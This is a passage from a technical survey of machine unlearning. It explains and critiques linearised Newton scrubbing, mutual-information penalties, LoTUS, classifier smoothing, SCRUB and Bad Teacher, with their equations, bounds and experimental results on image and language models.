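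The penalty raises the loss when $w_2$ is not zero, and once the forget example is gone, a nonzero $w_2$ does not reduce the rest of the loss. The penalty also gives the loss a single minimum, so if training converges, the gold weights no longer depend on the random seed or the starting point. However, it lowers the gold model's prediction for the retain example from 1 to 0.91.

### Computing the step without the Hessian

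The Hessian of a deep network is too large to store, so Golatkar and colleagues find the step by solving another minimisation problem. Let $g$ be the gradient of the retain loss at the current user weights and $B$ the Hessian of that loss. They minimise

$$\hat{L}(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}v^T B v - g^T v$$

The gradient of this auxiliary loss is $Bv - g$, which is zero when $v = B^{-1}g$, exactly the Newton step. The term with the Hessian is easy to calculate because the model is linear:

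$$v^T B v = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r}\big\|\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,v\big\|^2 + \mu\|v\|^2$$

Here $D_r$ is the remaining user data. The product $\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,v$, called a Jacobian-vector product, measures how quickly the outputs for $x$ change as the weights move along $v$. A modified forward pass through the network computes it for about twice the cost of an ordinary one, so the Hessian never has to exist in memory. (The main text of the paper omits the division by $|D_r|$, which would make the step too short, but the appendix includes it.)

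For each deletion request, the owner computes $g$ with one full pass over $D_r$. Starting from $v = 0$, the owner then minimises $\hat{L}$ by stochastic gradient descent for a few passes, subtracts the result from the user weights and adds Gaussian noise:

$$w_u \mapsto w_u - v + \sigma n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noise is needed because a few passes don't reach the exact minimum. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.9 corrects $w_1$ almost immediately. The loss is much flatter along $w_2$, where each step removes only 9% of the error. After 25 steps $w_2$ is still 0.15 instead of 0, and the noise has to hide that difference. A larger $\mu$ would speed up the correction.

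The next request starts from the noisy weights that the last one produced. Memory use no longer grows with the square of the number of images, as it did with the kernel matrix, so the method can handle datasets of ordinary size.

### When fine-tuning on the retain set works

If the owner skips the full pass and estimates $g$ from the same small batches as the rest of $\hat{L}$, the algorithm becomes plain fine-tuning on the retain set, the baseline that failed in the 2019 experiments. Because the loss is quadratic, the retain gradient at the current weights $u = w_u - v$ is $g - Bv$, so a descent step on $\hat{L}$ moves $u$ exactly as a step of ordinary training on the retain set would.

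Fine-tuning works here because the loss has only one minimum and the original model is not at it. In the two-weight example, the gradient along $w_2$ comes entirely from the penalty, so fine-tuning shrinks $w_2$ to zero. If $\mu$ were zero, the original model would already fit the retain example and fine-tuning would leave it at $(1,2)$, much as it barely changes an ordinary deep network. Ordinary training often uses weight decay too, but weight decay cannot give a non-convex loss a single minimum.

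Golatkar and colleagues tested both versions, and both removed information. For the same number of steps, computing $g$ in full gave a lower test error and left less information, because the random choice of batches affected the result less.

### How much information remains after many requests

Suppose the owner receives $K$ requests, each for a fraction $r$ of the data, and takes $\tau$ steps of gradient descent for each one. Golatkar and colleagues bound the mutual information $I$ between all the forgotten data and the final weights:

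$$I \le \frac{\gamma^{\tau}c_0\left(c_1\dfrac{r^2}{\sigma^2} + d\right) + \dfrac{c_2}{b\,\sigma^2}}{1 - (1+\alpha)\gamma^{\tau}}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{\mu^2}{\beta^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of user weights, $b$ is the batch size, $\beta$ is the highest curvature of the loss, and $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The proof also introduces $\alpha$, a positive number small enough to keep the denominator above zero.

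Each gradient descent step shrinks the squared distance to the retrained weights, and $\gamma^\tau$ limits how much of it remains after $\tau$ steps. A larger penalty $\mu$ makes $\gamma$ smaller, so fewer steps are needed.

The term $r^2/\sigma^2$ measures how far a deletion can move the minimum relative to the size of the noise. That distance grows at most in proportion to $r$, so doubling the data deleted in each request quadruples the term.

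The number of weights, $d$, matters because of the noise from the previous request. This noise has an average squared length of $d\sigma^2$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves $d$. Adding more noise therefore does not reduce this term, but taking more steps does.

Stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate never settles exactly at the minimum, because each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. The term $c_2/(b\sigma^2)$ accounts for this and falls with larger batches or more noise, but not with more steps, so extra steps eventually stop helping.

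The denominator accounts for errors carried over from earlier requests. If a tenth of the error survives each new request, the total after any number of requests is at most $1/(1-0.1) \approx 1.11$ times the error from a single request. $K$ therefore does not appear in the bound, although the proof assumes that at least half of the data remains.

This result is better for repeated deletions than the square-root growth in noise that Shang and colleagues found, but its guarantee is weaker. It covers only the final weights, while theirs covers all the published models together. The bound therefore does not limit what someone could learn by comparing weights saved before and after a deletion.

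The bound is also far too loose to certify a realistic model. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on linearised networks, measured a ratio of about 1,480 between the highest and lowest curvature. With that ratio in place of $\beta/\mu$, it would take five million steps to reduce $\gamma^\tau$ to a tenth, whereas four passes over 6,000 images in batches of 64 take only about 375. Even with $\gamma^\tau$ at a tenth, the bound would allow hundreds of thousands of nats for a million user weights. The real algorithm probably converges much faster than this worst case, since the experiments used momentum and a falling learning rate, neither of which the theorem covers. The bound is more useful for showing which settings reduce leakage, and in the experiments the remaining information fell with more noise and more passes.

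### The experiments published in 2021

Golatkar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and linearised only its final layers. They tested it on six image datasets: everyday objects (Caltech-256), indoor scenes (MIT-67), dog breeds, bird species, aircraft models and CIFAR-10. They removed a random 10% of the training data in ten requests of 1% each.

Two or three passes over the data were enough for each request, while retraining the user weights took 50, so forgetting was 16 to 25 times faster. The main comparisons used three passes on three of the datasets and four on the others, where forgetting was 12.5 times faster.

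They compared the scrubbed models with retrained ones by activation distance, relearn time, an entropy-based membership attack, and error on the forget, retain and test sets. The scrubbed models were close to the retrained ones on every measure. The original model and one scrubbed with Fisher noise differed more from the retrained models, most clearly in relearn time. The method also matched retraining when they removed a whole class of objects or aircraft in one request.

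These tests were much larger than those of the kernel method. However, the match with retraining is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary network, because the gold model is also linearised and the training loss has a single minimum.

Golatkar and colleagues write that their method does not have to trade accuracy for forgetting, but the settings in their appendix weaken this claim. They used a weight decay of 0.00001 to compare the linearised model's accuracy with an ordinary network's. They raised it to 0.0005 or 0.001 for the forgetting experiments because stronger weight decay makes forgetting easier, though they also found that too much weight decay harms accuracy. The good forgetting results therefore came from different models than the ones that matched ordinary networks in accuracy.

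Adding 30% of the aircraft images to ImageNet as core data reduced both the test error and the information left after forgetting. With core data this close to the users' task, the core network can already recognise aircraft, so the user weights have less to correct and the linear approximation is more accurate. The main results for birds and aircraft used core data of this kind, so they depend on nearly a third of the images never being withdrawn.

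This assumption may be hard to satisfy. Under the GDPR, personal data is not exempt from deletion requests just because it is public, and collections such as ImageNet contain photographs of people. If someone in the core data makes a successful deletion request, the owner has to retrain the core network and then the user weights, which are corrections to the old core network.

### What a linear model gives up

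The method is worth using only if a linearised network performs about as well as an ordinary one. Early linearised networks performed barely better than retraining the last layer alone. Achille and colleagues found three changes that closed much of the gap with ordinary networks, and called the result linear quadratic fine-tuning (LQF).

The most important change was to replace cross-entropy with squared error. A linearised output sums the effects of tens of millions of weights and can easily become so large that cross-entropy no longer gives a useful gradient. Squared error keeps the outputs near their targets.

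They also rescaled each update with K-FAC, an approximation of the curvature. During ordinary training, the weights drift to regions where the curvature is more even. In one network, the ratio of highest to lowest curvature fell from about 1,480 to 180. A linearised network's curvature never changes, so the optimiser has to compensate for the unevenness.

Finally, they replaced ReLU units with leaky ones, which let a small part of a negative input through. A ReLU unit that outputs zero has no gradient, and in a linearised network this can permanently stop its weights from updating. Golatkar and colleagues adopted the squared error and the leaky units but used plain stochastic gradient descent to keep their analysis simple.

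The test errors of Achille and colleagues, in percent, show where this works:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Earlier linearisation | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Everyday objects | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Birds | 19.6 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| Aircraft | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |

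Linearising the network adds almost no error on scenes and everyday objects, which resemble ImageNet. It more than doubles the error on cars and aircraft, because the network has to learn distinctions that its pretraining barely covered, and a small change to the weights is not enough. A different way of combining the features in the last layer reduced the error to 16.3% for cars and 29.2% for aircraft, still well above the error of ordinary fine-tuning.

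Achille and colleagues also used the linear model to estimate how much its predictions would change if a single training image were removed. Removing images of easily confused flowers, such as two similar kinds of marigold and daisy, changed the predictions most, while removing near-duplicates hardly changed them. Some deletion requests therefore leave the original model much further from a model retrained without the deleted images than other requests of the same size.

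### Tangent transformers

Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, linearised ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Linearising and training only its last attention block gave an average accuracy of 84.3% on seven datasets, compared with 85.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same block. Aircraft were again difficult, with an accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary fine-tuning of that block and 77.7% for ordinary fine-tuning of seven blocks.

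Tangent transformers remove data by splitting it into shards, as in SISA, instead of taking a Newton step. A separate set of user weights is trained on each shard, and the sets are then averaged. Because the outputs are linear in these weights, one network with the averaged weights gives exactly the average of the separate networks' outputs. Each prediction therefore requires running only one network, whereas SISA has to run all of them.

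The owner deletes a shard by subtracting its weights from the average. This needs no training and removes all of the shard's influence, but it discards everyone else's data in that shard. With 50 shards, Liu and colleagues could drop 25 and lose only 4.0 points of accuracy, and their method was on average 11 points more accurate than SISA. To delete only one example, the owner can retrain the shard that contains it on the remaining examples, which is about 50 times faster than retraining on everything.

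Splitting the data lowers accuracy even before anyone asks for a deletion. With 50 shards, average accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 84.3% for a single linearised model trained on all the data. Accuracy fell by less than three points for everyday objects, but from 67.2% to 41.5% for cars. Liu and colleagues also warn that sharding can harm rare classes, since each shard contains few examples of them. Predictions from a linearised model can take up to twice the computation of an ordinary network, though the increase is small if only the last block is linearised.

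Linear models also seem to tolerate noise better. When Liu and colleagues trained the last attention block on bird images with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, the linearised model reached 46.3% accuracy and the ordinary one 11.0%. Much of this gap came from adding noise to so many weights. When they trained only the block's bias terms, the linearised model reached 44.5% and the ordinary one 41.9%.

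### Using public data to reduce the noise

Permanent data can also help a network that does not separate its weights. *Langevin Unlearning* (2024) trains a model by noisy gradient descent and unlearns by continuing the noisy training on the retain set, much like certified noisy fine-tuning. In 2026, *Unlearning with Asymmetric Sources* extended this method to training sets that include public data that nobody will ask to delete. The public data makes unlearning more efficient without extra noise.

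A simple average roughly illustrates why public data reduces the noise needed to hide a deletion. If a model averages 100 private numbers between 0 and 1, deleting one changes the result by at most 0.01. Adding 900 public numbers to the average lowers that maximum to 0.001, so a tenth of the noise hides the deletion equally well. But if the public numbers come from a different population, the average may be wrong for the users even if it is precise and private. *Unlearning with Asymmetric Sources* likewise finds that performance can fall when the public and private data differ greatly.

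Similar data can replace the retain set when the owner no longer has it. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) computes the unlearning update from a surrogate dataset, and adds more noise the further the surrogate is from the original data.

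## Fine-tuning with a mutual-information penalty

Golatkar and colleagues used mutual information to bound the information left after scrubbing, which required comparing the scrubbed model with a retrained one. Several later methods include an information-theoretic quantity in the fine-tuning objective, or derive the objective from one, and need only the data and the current model. They do this mostly by comparing the model's behaviour on the forget set with its behaviour on other examples. A model can score zero on that comparison and still be very different from a retrained model.

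### Guessing where an example came from

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, start from a guessing game. A fair coin $Z$ decides whether to draw an example $X$ from the retain set alone or from the retain and forget sets mixed in their original proportions. An observer sees the model's output $f(X)$ and guesses how the coin fell. Fine-tuning minimises

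$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(D_r) + \gamma\, I(f(X);Z)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy on the retain set and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The information is between a single output and the coin. If $P_1$ is the distribution of outputs on the retain set, $P_0$ the distribution on the mixture and $M$ their average, then

$$I(f(X);Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,M)$$

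This quantity is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The full distribution of a network's outputs is hard to estimate, so for image classifiers, Xu and Strohmer average the class probabilities over the retain images and over the mixture, then calculate the divergence between the two averages. They call this a softmax proxy, after the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and state that it is not the full mutual information.

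The proxy can underestimate the leaked information but cannot overestimate it, because the averaged probabilities describe a label drawn at random from the model's prediction, and drawing a label loses information. A guarantee needs an upper bound on the leak, but a proxy of 0.01 nats is compatible with a leak of more than 0.01 nats. Training may also lower the proxy without reducing the leak.

### A penalty of zero with nothing forgotten

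Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs. The retain and forget sets are each half cats and half dogs, and the forget set makes up 10% of the training data. The original model gives the correct class a probability of 99% on every training photograph. The gold model does the same on the retain set but gives the correct class only 80% on the forget set. A third model labels every cat in the forget set as a dog and every dog in it as a cat.

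| Model | Correct class, retained photos | Correct class, removed photos | Softmax proxy (nats) | Full information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Gold | 99% | 80% | 0 | 0.036 |
| Swapped labels | 99% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The proxy is zero in every row because each model's average prediction is 50% cat on both sets. The full mutual information is misleading because it penalises the gold model but not the original. The original model's outputs have the same distribution on the removed photographs as on the rest of its training data, so they carry no information about the coin. Its penalty is already zero, and minimising the penalty perfectly would leave it unchanged. The gold model's predictions are less confident on the removed photographs, which distinguishes them from the rest, so its penalty is as high as it can be with a forget set of this size.

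The penalty has a larger value to reduce when the forget set has a different mix of classes. If all the removed photographs are cats, the proxy is about 0.0012 nats for the original model and about 0.00045 for the gold one. It reaches zero only when the model gives the removed cats an average probability of 50%, so fine-tuning moves the model toward the gold one and then past it. The owner should stop when the proxy falls to a little over a third of its starting value, but cannot know that without the gold model's predictions.

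A theorem in the same paper allows for this. Xu and Strohmer bound the distance between the unlearned and gold models' outputs by the sum of three terms. The first depends on how well both models fit the retain set, and the second on the square root of the penalty. The third is the difference between the gold model's outputs on the retain set and on the mixture, and it remains when the penalty is zero. The theorem also pools the outputs of all examples, so exchanging the predictions for two removed photographs would not change the distance it bounds.

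A bound on the mutual information also gives a certificate that needs no retrained model. If the true mutual information is at most $\mu$, then an output changes the odds on the coin by a factor of more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ with probability at most $\sqrt{2\mu}/\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. This certificate is nearly uninformative for small forget sets. If 100 of 50,000 images are to be forgotten, the mixture is 99.8% retain data, and no model can reveal more than about 0.0007 nats about the coin. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the certificate then guarantees that at least about 92% of outputs change the odds by no more than a factor of $e$ for any model, including one that has forgotten nothing.

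### The MNIST trajectories

Xu and Strohmer tested the penalty on MNIST, whose training set has 60,000 handwritten digits. They removed 99.5% of the threes, leaving about 30. The forget set was therefore almost a whole class, which is the kind of case where the penalty can have an effect. They compared it with two gradient-ascent methods, Grad-Diff and KL+CE. Grad-Diff works like the negative-gradient baseline of 2019. KL+CE also raises the loss on the forget set, but it keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

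With the penalty, accuracy on the removed threes fell smoothly toward that of a network retrained without them, and accuracy on the retain set stayed high. These results held for three penalty strengths and varied little over five random splits. The gradient-ascent methods were much more sensitive to their settings. Some runs stayed close to the original model, while others fell toward chance accuracy.

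Xu and Strohmer argue that gradient ascent trains a model away from certain predictions without specifying what it should predict instead. They illustrate this with a model whose outputs should be spread evenly between −3 and 3 but cluster around 0 because of the forget set. The penalty spread the clustered outputs more evenly, while gradient ascent tended to push them toward the ends of the range.

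The stopping rules probably helped too. Fine-tuning with the penalty stopped once the proxy had fallen by 15% on held-out images, so most of the penalty remained. Reducing it to zero would have required spreading the average prediction for a removed three almost evenly over the other nine digits, but a network that has rarely seen a three would more likely mistake it for a similar digit, such as a five or an eight. Grad-Diff could run until accuracy on the forget set was within two points of chance, and KL+CE ran for all 30 epochs, so the comparison is partly between stopping rules.

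In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) apply the same penalty to language models by averaging the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a Harry Potter novel and Llama-3.2-1B on a recent memoir, then unlearned part of each text. Accuracy on the retained, removed and unseen text came close to that of models fine-tuned only on the retained part. After they removed three Harry Potter characters one after another, perplexity on general text (lower is better) was 38.5, compared with 61,550 for a gradient-ascent method. They write that it is still unknown how the method reaches the retrained baseline. Part of the reason may be that they report each method at its best setting and epoch. The Harry Potter baseline is also not a strict gold model, since the novel was probably in GPT-2's pretraining data.

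### An upper bound on a different quantity

A penalty on outputs doesn't account for what happens inside the network. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the internal representations of unlearned image classifiers with those of a population of retrained ones. Many methods that passed the usual output tests left representations outside the range found in the retrained networks, and the forgotten information came back when the unlearned networks were trained on it again.

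*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) works on the representations directly, by training a small transformation inserted after the network's second-to-last layer. The training minimises an upper bound on the mutual information between each forget image and its transformed representation, which is treated as if it carried Gaussian noise. In practice, the loss pulls each forget image's representation toward those of randomly chosen training examples, while a second term keeps the retain images' representations where they were.

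Even with a valid bound, the penalty does not target the gold model. If the information were zero, every forget image would have the same distribution of representations, so the network could not tell a removed cat from a removed dog, whereas a gold model usually can. The original weights also stay in place, so anyone who has them can remove the transformation.

### LoTUS and the level of unseen data

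LoTUS takes its target from an information equation but never calculates the information. Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, consider a random image $X_f$ from the forget set and a random image $X$ from the whole dataset. They split what the output reveals about the forget image into two parts:

$$I(f(X_f);X_f) = I(f(X_f);X) + I(f(X_f);X_f \mid X)$$

The first part is *global information*, such as the body shape that all cats share. The second is specific to the forget set, such as the fur pattern of one cat. The gold model was trained without the forget set and has only the global part, so unlearning should keep that part and remove the other.

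To estimate the global part, Spartalis and colleagues use images the original model never trained on. It cannot have memorised anything specific about them, so whatever it knows about them must be global. If the unseen images resemble the forget set, the unlearned model should know as much about the forget set as the original model knows about the unseen images. They then replace information with accuracy, which is easy to measure:

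$$\mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{unlearned}}, D_f) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{original}}, D_{\text{unseen}})$$

This target is sensible even without the theory, because gold models in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues classified removed images about as well as ordinary test images on average. The theoretical argument for it is much weaker. It relies on Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest possible error for a given amount of uncertainty. In that inequality, an error means failing to identify *which image* the model was shown, but the target measures how accurately the model predicts the image's class. And if a network gives 5,000 images 5,000 different outputs, those outputs carry $\ln 5000 \approx 8.5$ nats about which image it was shown, whether or not it trained on them. The accuracy target is therefore a proxy for a quantity that may not distinguish the original model from the gold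 one.

During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model supplies softened predictions for the forget set, and the unlearned model learns to match them. The amount of softening depends on a temperature:

$$\tau = \exp\big(\alpha\,[\mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{unlearned}}, D_f) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{original}}, D_{\text{unseen}})]\big)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, a forget-set accuracy of 100% and a target of 90% give a temperature of 1.22, which softens a two-class prediction of 99% to 97.7%. If forget-set accuracy falls below the target, the temperature drops below 1 and sharpens the predictions.

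Softening alone leaves the same class on top, so LoTUS also adds random noise to the scores. With the kind of noise it uses (Gumbel noise), each class comes out on top as often as the original model's probability for it. A label with 99% still wins 99% of the time, whatever the temperature. This may be why LoTUS often misses its own target. Spartalis and colleagues removed 10% of the training images from ResNet-18 networks, with these accuracies on the forget set:

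| Dataset | LoTUS | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 57% |
| TinyImageNet | 91% | 58% |

LoTUS still had the smallest average gap from the gold model among the nine methods tested on these datasets, averaged over accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and under a membership attack. Spartalis and colleagues regard its high accuracy on the forget set as preserved usefulness, since its output probabilities were closer to the gold model's than those of any other method. But unlearning should remove the advantage that the 24 extra points on CIFAR-100 represent. Even a model that met the target exactly could differ from the gold model, because it could make the same number of mistakes on different images.

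The method assumes that only part of a class is to be forgotten. To forget a whole class, Spartalis and colleagues set the target to zero, because a gold model never learns to recognise that class.

The LoTUS paper also proposes a measure for model owners who cannot retrain, the *retrain-free Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For each class, it compares the unlearned model's average prediction on the forget set with the original model's average prediction on unseen images. Its correlation with the divergence from a gold model averaged 0.92 over ten combinations of network and dataset. This makes it useful for ranking methods, but averaging over a class can hide individual images that the model still remembers. On ImageNet, where the paper did not include a retrained model, LoTUS lowered the measure by only 9% from the original model's value, while plain fine-tuning nearly doubled it.

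### Smoothing the classifier around a forget example

Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, ask how much information a model gained from one example, and use neither unseen nor retain data. Removing one black cat from a dataset of a million black cats and a million white dogs should hardly change the classifier, because the classifier can infer the missing cat from the others.

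Their two variables are the example, $X$, and its neighbourhood, $Y$, meaning the inputs within a small distance of it. The quantity is the conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$, the uncertainty that remains about the example once its neighbourhood is known. It is close to zero for the black cat and high for an example that the model had to memorise. Foster and colleagues do not estimate or bound this entropy. They reason that a classifier's output should change little around an example it can infer from similar ones, and they minimise

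$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{\|f(x) - f(x+\xi)\|}{\|\xi\|}\right]$$

where $x$ is a forget example and $\xi$ is random noise. The loss measures how steeply the output changes around the example.

A classifier's output changes fastest at the boundary between two classes. Flattening the output around a forget example near the boundary pulls the boundary closer, and the model becomes less certain or changes its answer. If the example lies deep inside its class, the output is already flat, so flattening changes little. For a simple classifier with $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the slope at $x = 1$ is 11 times the slope at $x = 4$. Foster and colleagues therefore expect the changes to stay local and leave the rest of the classifier intact, so they do not use the retain set to repair it.

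A loss of zero means only that the output is constant around the example. If a network has memorised the label "chair" for an image of a cat and also outputs "chair" for every slightly altered copy, the loss is already zero, so the memorised label stays.

The experiments gave mixed results. After unlearning the rocket class of CIFAR-100, a vision transformer still classified 51.9% of rockets correctly, compared with 0% for a retrained model. When rockets were only a subset of a larger class, the unlearned model classified 0% correctly, compared with 22.3% for the retrained one, so it had forgotten too much. After unlearning 100 random CIFAR-10 images, the model's accuracy on them was 98.0%, close to the retrained model's 98.8%, but the original model's 100% left little to forget. A membership attack labelled 90.8% of those images as training data before unlearning, 78.8% after unlearning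 and 91.8% after retraining, so by this measure the method moved the model further from the retrained one. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings and has no certificate, and warn that an organisation could wrongly believe it had removed someone's data.

Better smoothing could not fix every case, because the forget set and the model may not contain enough information to determine the gold model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows this with a classifier that places its threshold midway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Suppose two datasets each have a negative example at 0 and a positive one at 4. The first also has a positive example at 6, and the second has one at 20. Both give a threshold of 2. Retraining without the 4 gives a threshold of 3 for the first dataset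 and 10 for the second. A method given only the original threshold and the deleted 4 receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot match both retrained thresholds.

For support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, Radić and colleagues prove that no such method can keep the result both useful and within a fixed distance of retraining for every dataset. A model can avoid this limit by storing more about its training data than ordinary training keeps. For a similar threshold classifier, handling deletions of up to $m$ examples requires on the order of $m$ times as much information about the dataset as the ordinary model holds.

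## Fine-tuning with a teacher or a stand-in for the gold model

The gold model does not exist when unlearning starts, so several methods fine-tune with another model, or another set of images, in its place. Most of them use *distillation*, in which one network (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher) instead of learning from labels alone. The student starts as a copy of the original model and becomes the unlearned model. How close it gets to the gold model depends largely on what it learns to output for the forget set.

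### Moving away from the original model

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, use the original model as the only teacher. Their method, SCRUB (scalable remembering and unlearning unbound), trains the student to agree with the teacher on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set. Let $d(x)$ be the KL divergence between their predictions for an input $x$, with the teacher first:

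$$d(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r} d(x) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f} d(x)$$

where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets, CE is the student's cross-entropy on the true labels, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first two terms preserve performance on the retain set. The last has a minus sign, so training increases the divergence on the forget set.

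When Kurmanji and colleagues minimised all three terms together, the loss oscillated, probably because moving away from the teacher on some images interferes with staying close to it on others. They therefore alternate between a *max-step*, which trains the student for one epoch on the forget set to increase the divergence, and a *min-step*, which trains it for one epoch on the retain set to reduce the first two terms. A few extra min-steps at the end repair any remaining damage. Training stops when the error on the forget set has risen without harm to the retain set, which usually takes only a few epochs.

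On the retain set, the original model is a reasonable stand-in for the gold model, since both fit that set almost perfectly. On the forget set, SCRUB has no stand-in and instead pushes the student away from the original model, which serves as the teacher. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the original model gave a removed cat a 99% probability of being a cat, and the gold model gave it 80%. The student's divergence from the teacher is 0.18 nats if it matches the gold model's prediction, 0.64 nats if it gives "cat" a probability of 50%, and 4.5 nats at 1%, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The forget term therefore rewards a confidently wrong answer more than the gold model's answer, and only the retain terms and the stopping rule limit how far the student moves toward the wrong answer.

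Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the right amount of forgetting depends on the reason for it. If a model learned a bias or wrong labels from the forget set, it should never repeat them, so a high error on that set is good. If a person has withdrawn their data, the error on it should be only as high as the gold model's.

They tested the repair of wrong labels on a small version of CIFAR-10 with five classes and 100 training images in each. They swapped the labels of 50 images in one class with those of 50 images in another, trained on the result, and then unlearned the 100 mislabelled images. The table gives the error (in percent) on test images from the two classes, averaged over three runs:

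| Model | ResNet-18 | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| Retrained (gold) | 24.0 | 19.0 |
| SCRUB | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| Kernel-based shift of 2020 | 37.5 | 36.7 |
| Fisher forgetting | 51.5 | 56.8 |

SCRUB repaired much more of the damage than either of the earlier scrubbing methods. On ResNet-18 its error was lower than the gold model's. This may be chance, or SCRUB may have learned something useful from the mislabelled images, which the gold model never saw, since moving the student away from a wrong label tends to move it toward the right one. That would be fine for repairing a model, but it would not remove the images' influence.

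### Rewinding to a reference error

For deletion requests, Kurmanji and colleagues add a step that undoes the overshoot. The owner saves the student after every epoch and sets aside validation images with the same mix of classes as the forget set, so a forget set of only cats gets a validation set of only cats. When SCRUB finishes, the owner measures the final student's error on the validation images and returns to the saved student whose error on the *forget set* is closest to that error. For example, if the saved students misclassify 1%, 12%, 30% and 70% of the forget set, and the final student misclassifies 15% of the validation images, the owner keeps the second.

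SCRUB assumes that the final student has forgotten as much as it can, so anything it still gets right on new cats must come from the retained cats. But SCRUB may also have damaged the student's general ability to recognise cats, since the removed cats look like other cats. The reference error would then be too high, and the owner would keep a student that has forgotten too much. LoTUS avoids this by measuring the original model on unseen images. Both methods match only an average error, not the errors on particular images.

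In one experiment, SCRUB unlearned 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. A simple membership attack could then tell the forgotten images from test images 78.0% of the time, up from 65.3% on the original model, so unlearning had made the forgotten images easier to identify. Rewinding reduced the attack's success rate to 58.7%, close to the 54.0% for the retrained model.

In the other three settings of that comparison, the final student was already the best match, so rewinding changed nothing. Kurmanji and colleagues expect rewinding to matter most for small forget sets, since the gold model then still classifies most of the removed images correctly. They also adapted LiRA, a stronger attack that trains many networks to estimate how a particular image scores on networks that have unlearned it and on networks never trained on it. SCRUB with rewinding resisted this attack better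 than the other methods they tested. They caution that SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee and may be unsuitable where one is necessary.

### A randomly initialised teacher

Instead of only moving the student away from the original model, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, give it a second teacher to imitate. This "incompetent" teacher is a network with random weights that has never trained on anything. Their method, usually known as Bad Teacher, minimises

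$$\mathcal{L}(x) = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{original}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{random}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

where $S$ is the student and $l$ is 1 for forget examples and 0 for retain examples. One epoch on the forget set and 30% of the retain set is enough, which makes the method about 70 times faster than retraining.

Neither the random teacher nor the gold model has learned from the forget set, but the gold model has learned from the remaining data. With ten classes, the random teacher gives each a probability of around 10%, while the gold model might give a removed image of a cat an 80% probability of being a cat. The mismatch remains even when the owner removes a whole class, because a student that imitates random guesses sometimes predicts the missing class. Chundawat and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18 and found that the student still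 classified 4.2% of that class's images correctly, which they attributed to the random teacher.

In many of their tests, however, the student's accuracy was close to the gold model's. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, such as "people", and removed one of the original classes, such as babies, from a ResNet-18 network. They measured accuracy on the removed images and the probability that a membership attack labelled those images as training data:

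| Removed images | Accuracy: original | Gold | Bad Teacher | Attack: original | Gold | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 82% | 3% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Babies | 93% | 82% | 77% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 97% | 83% | 84% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

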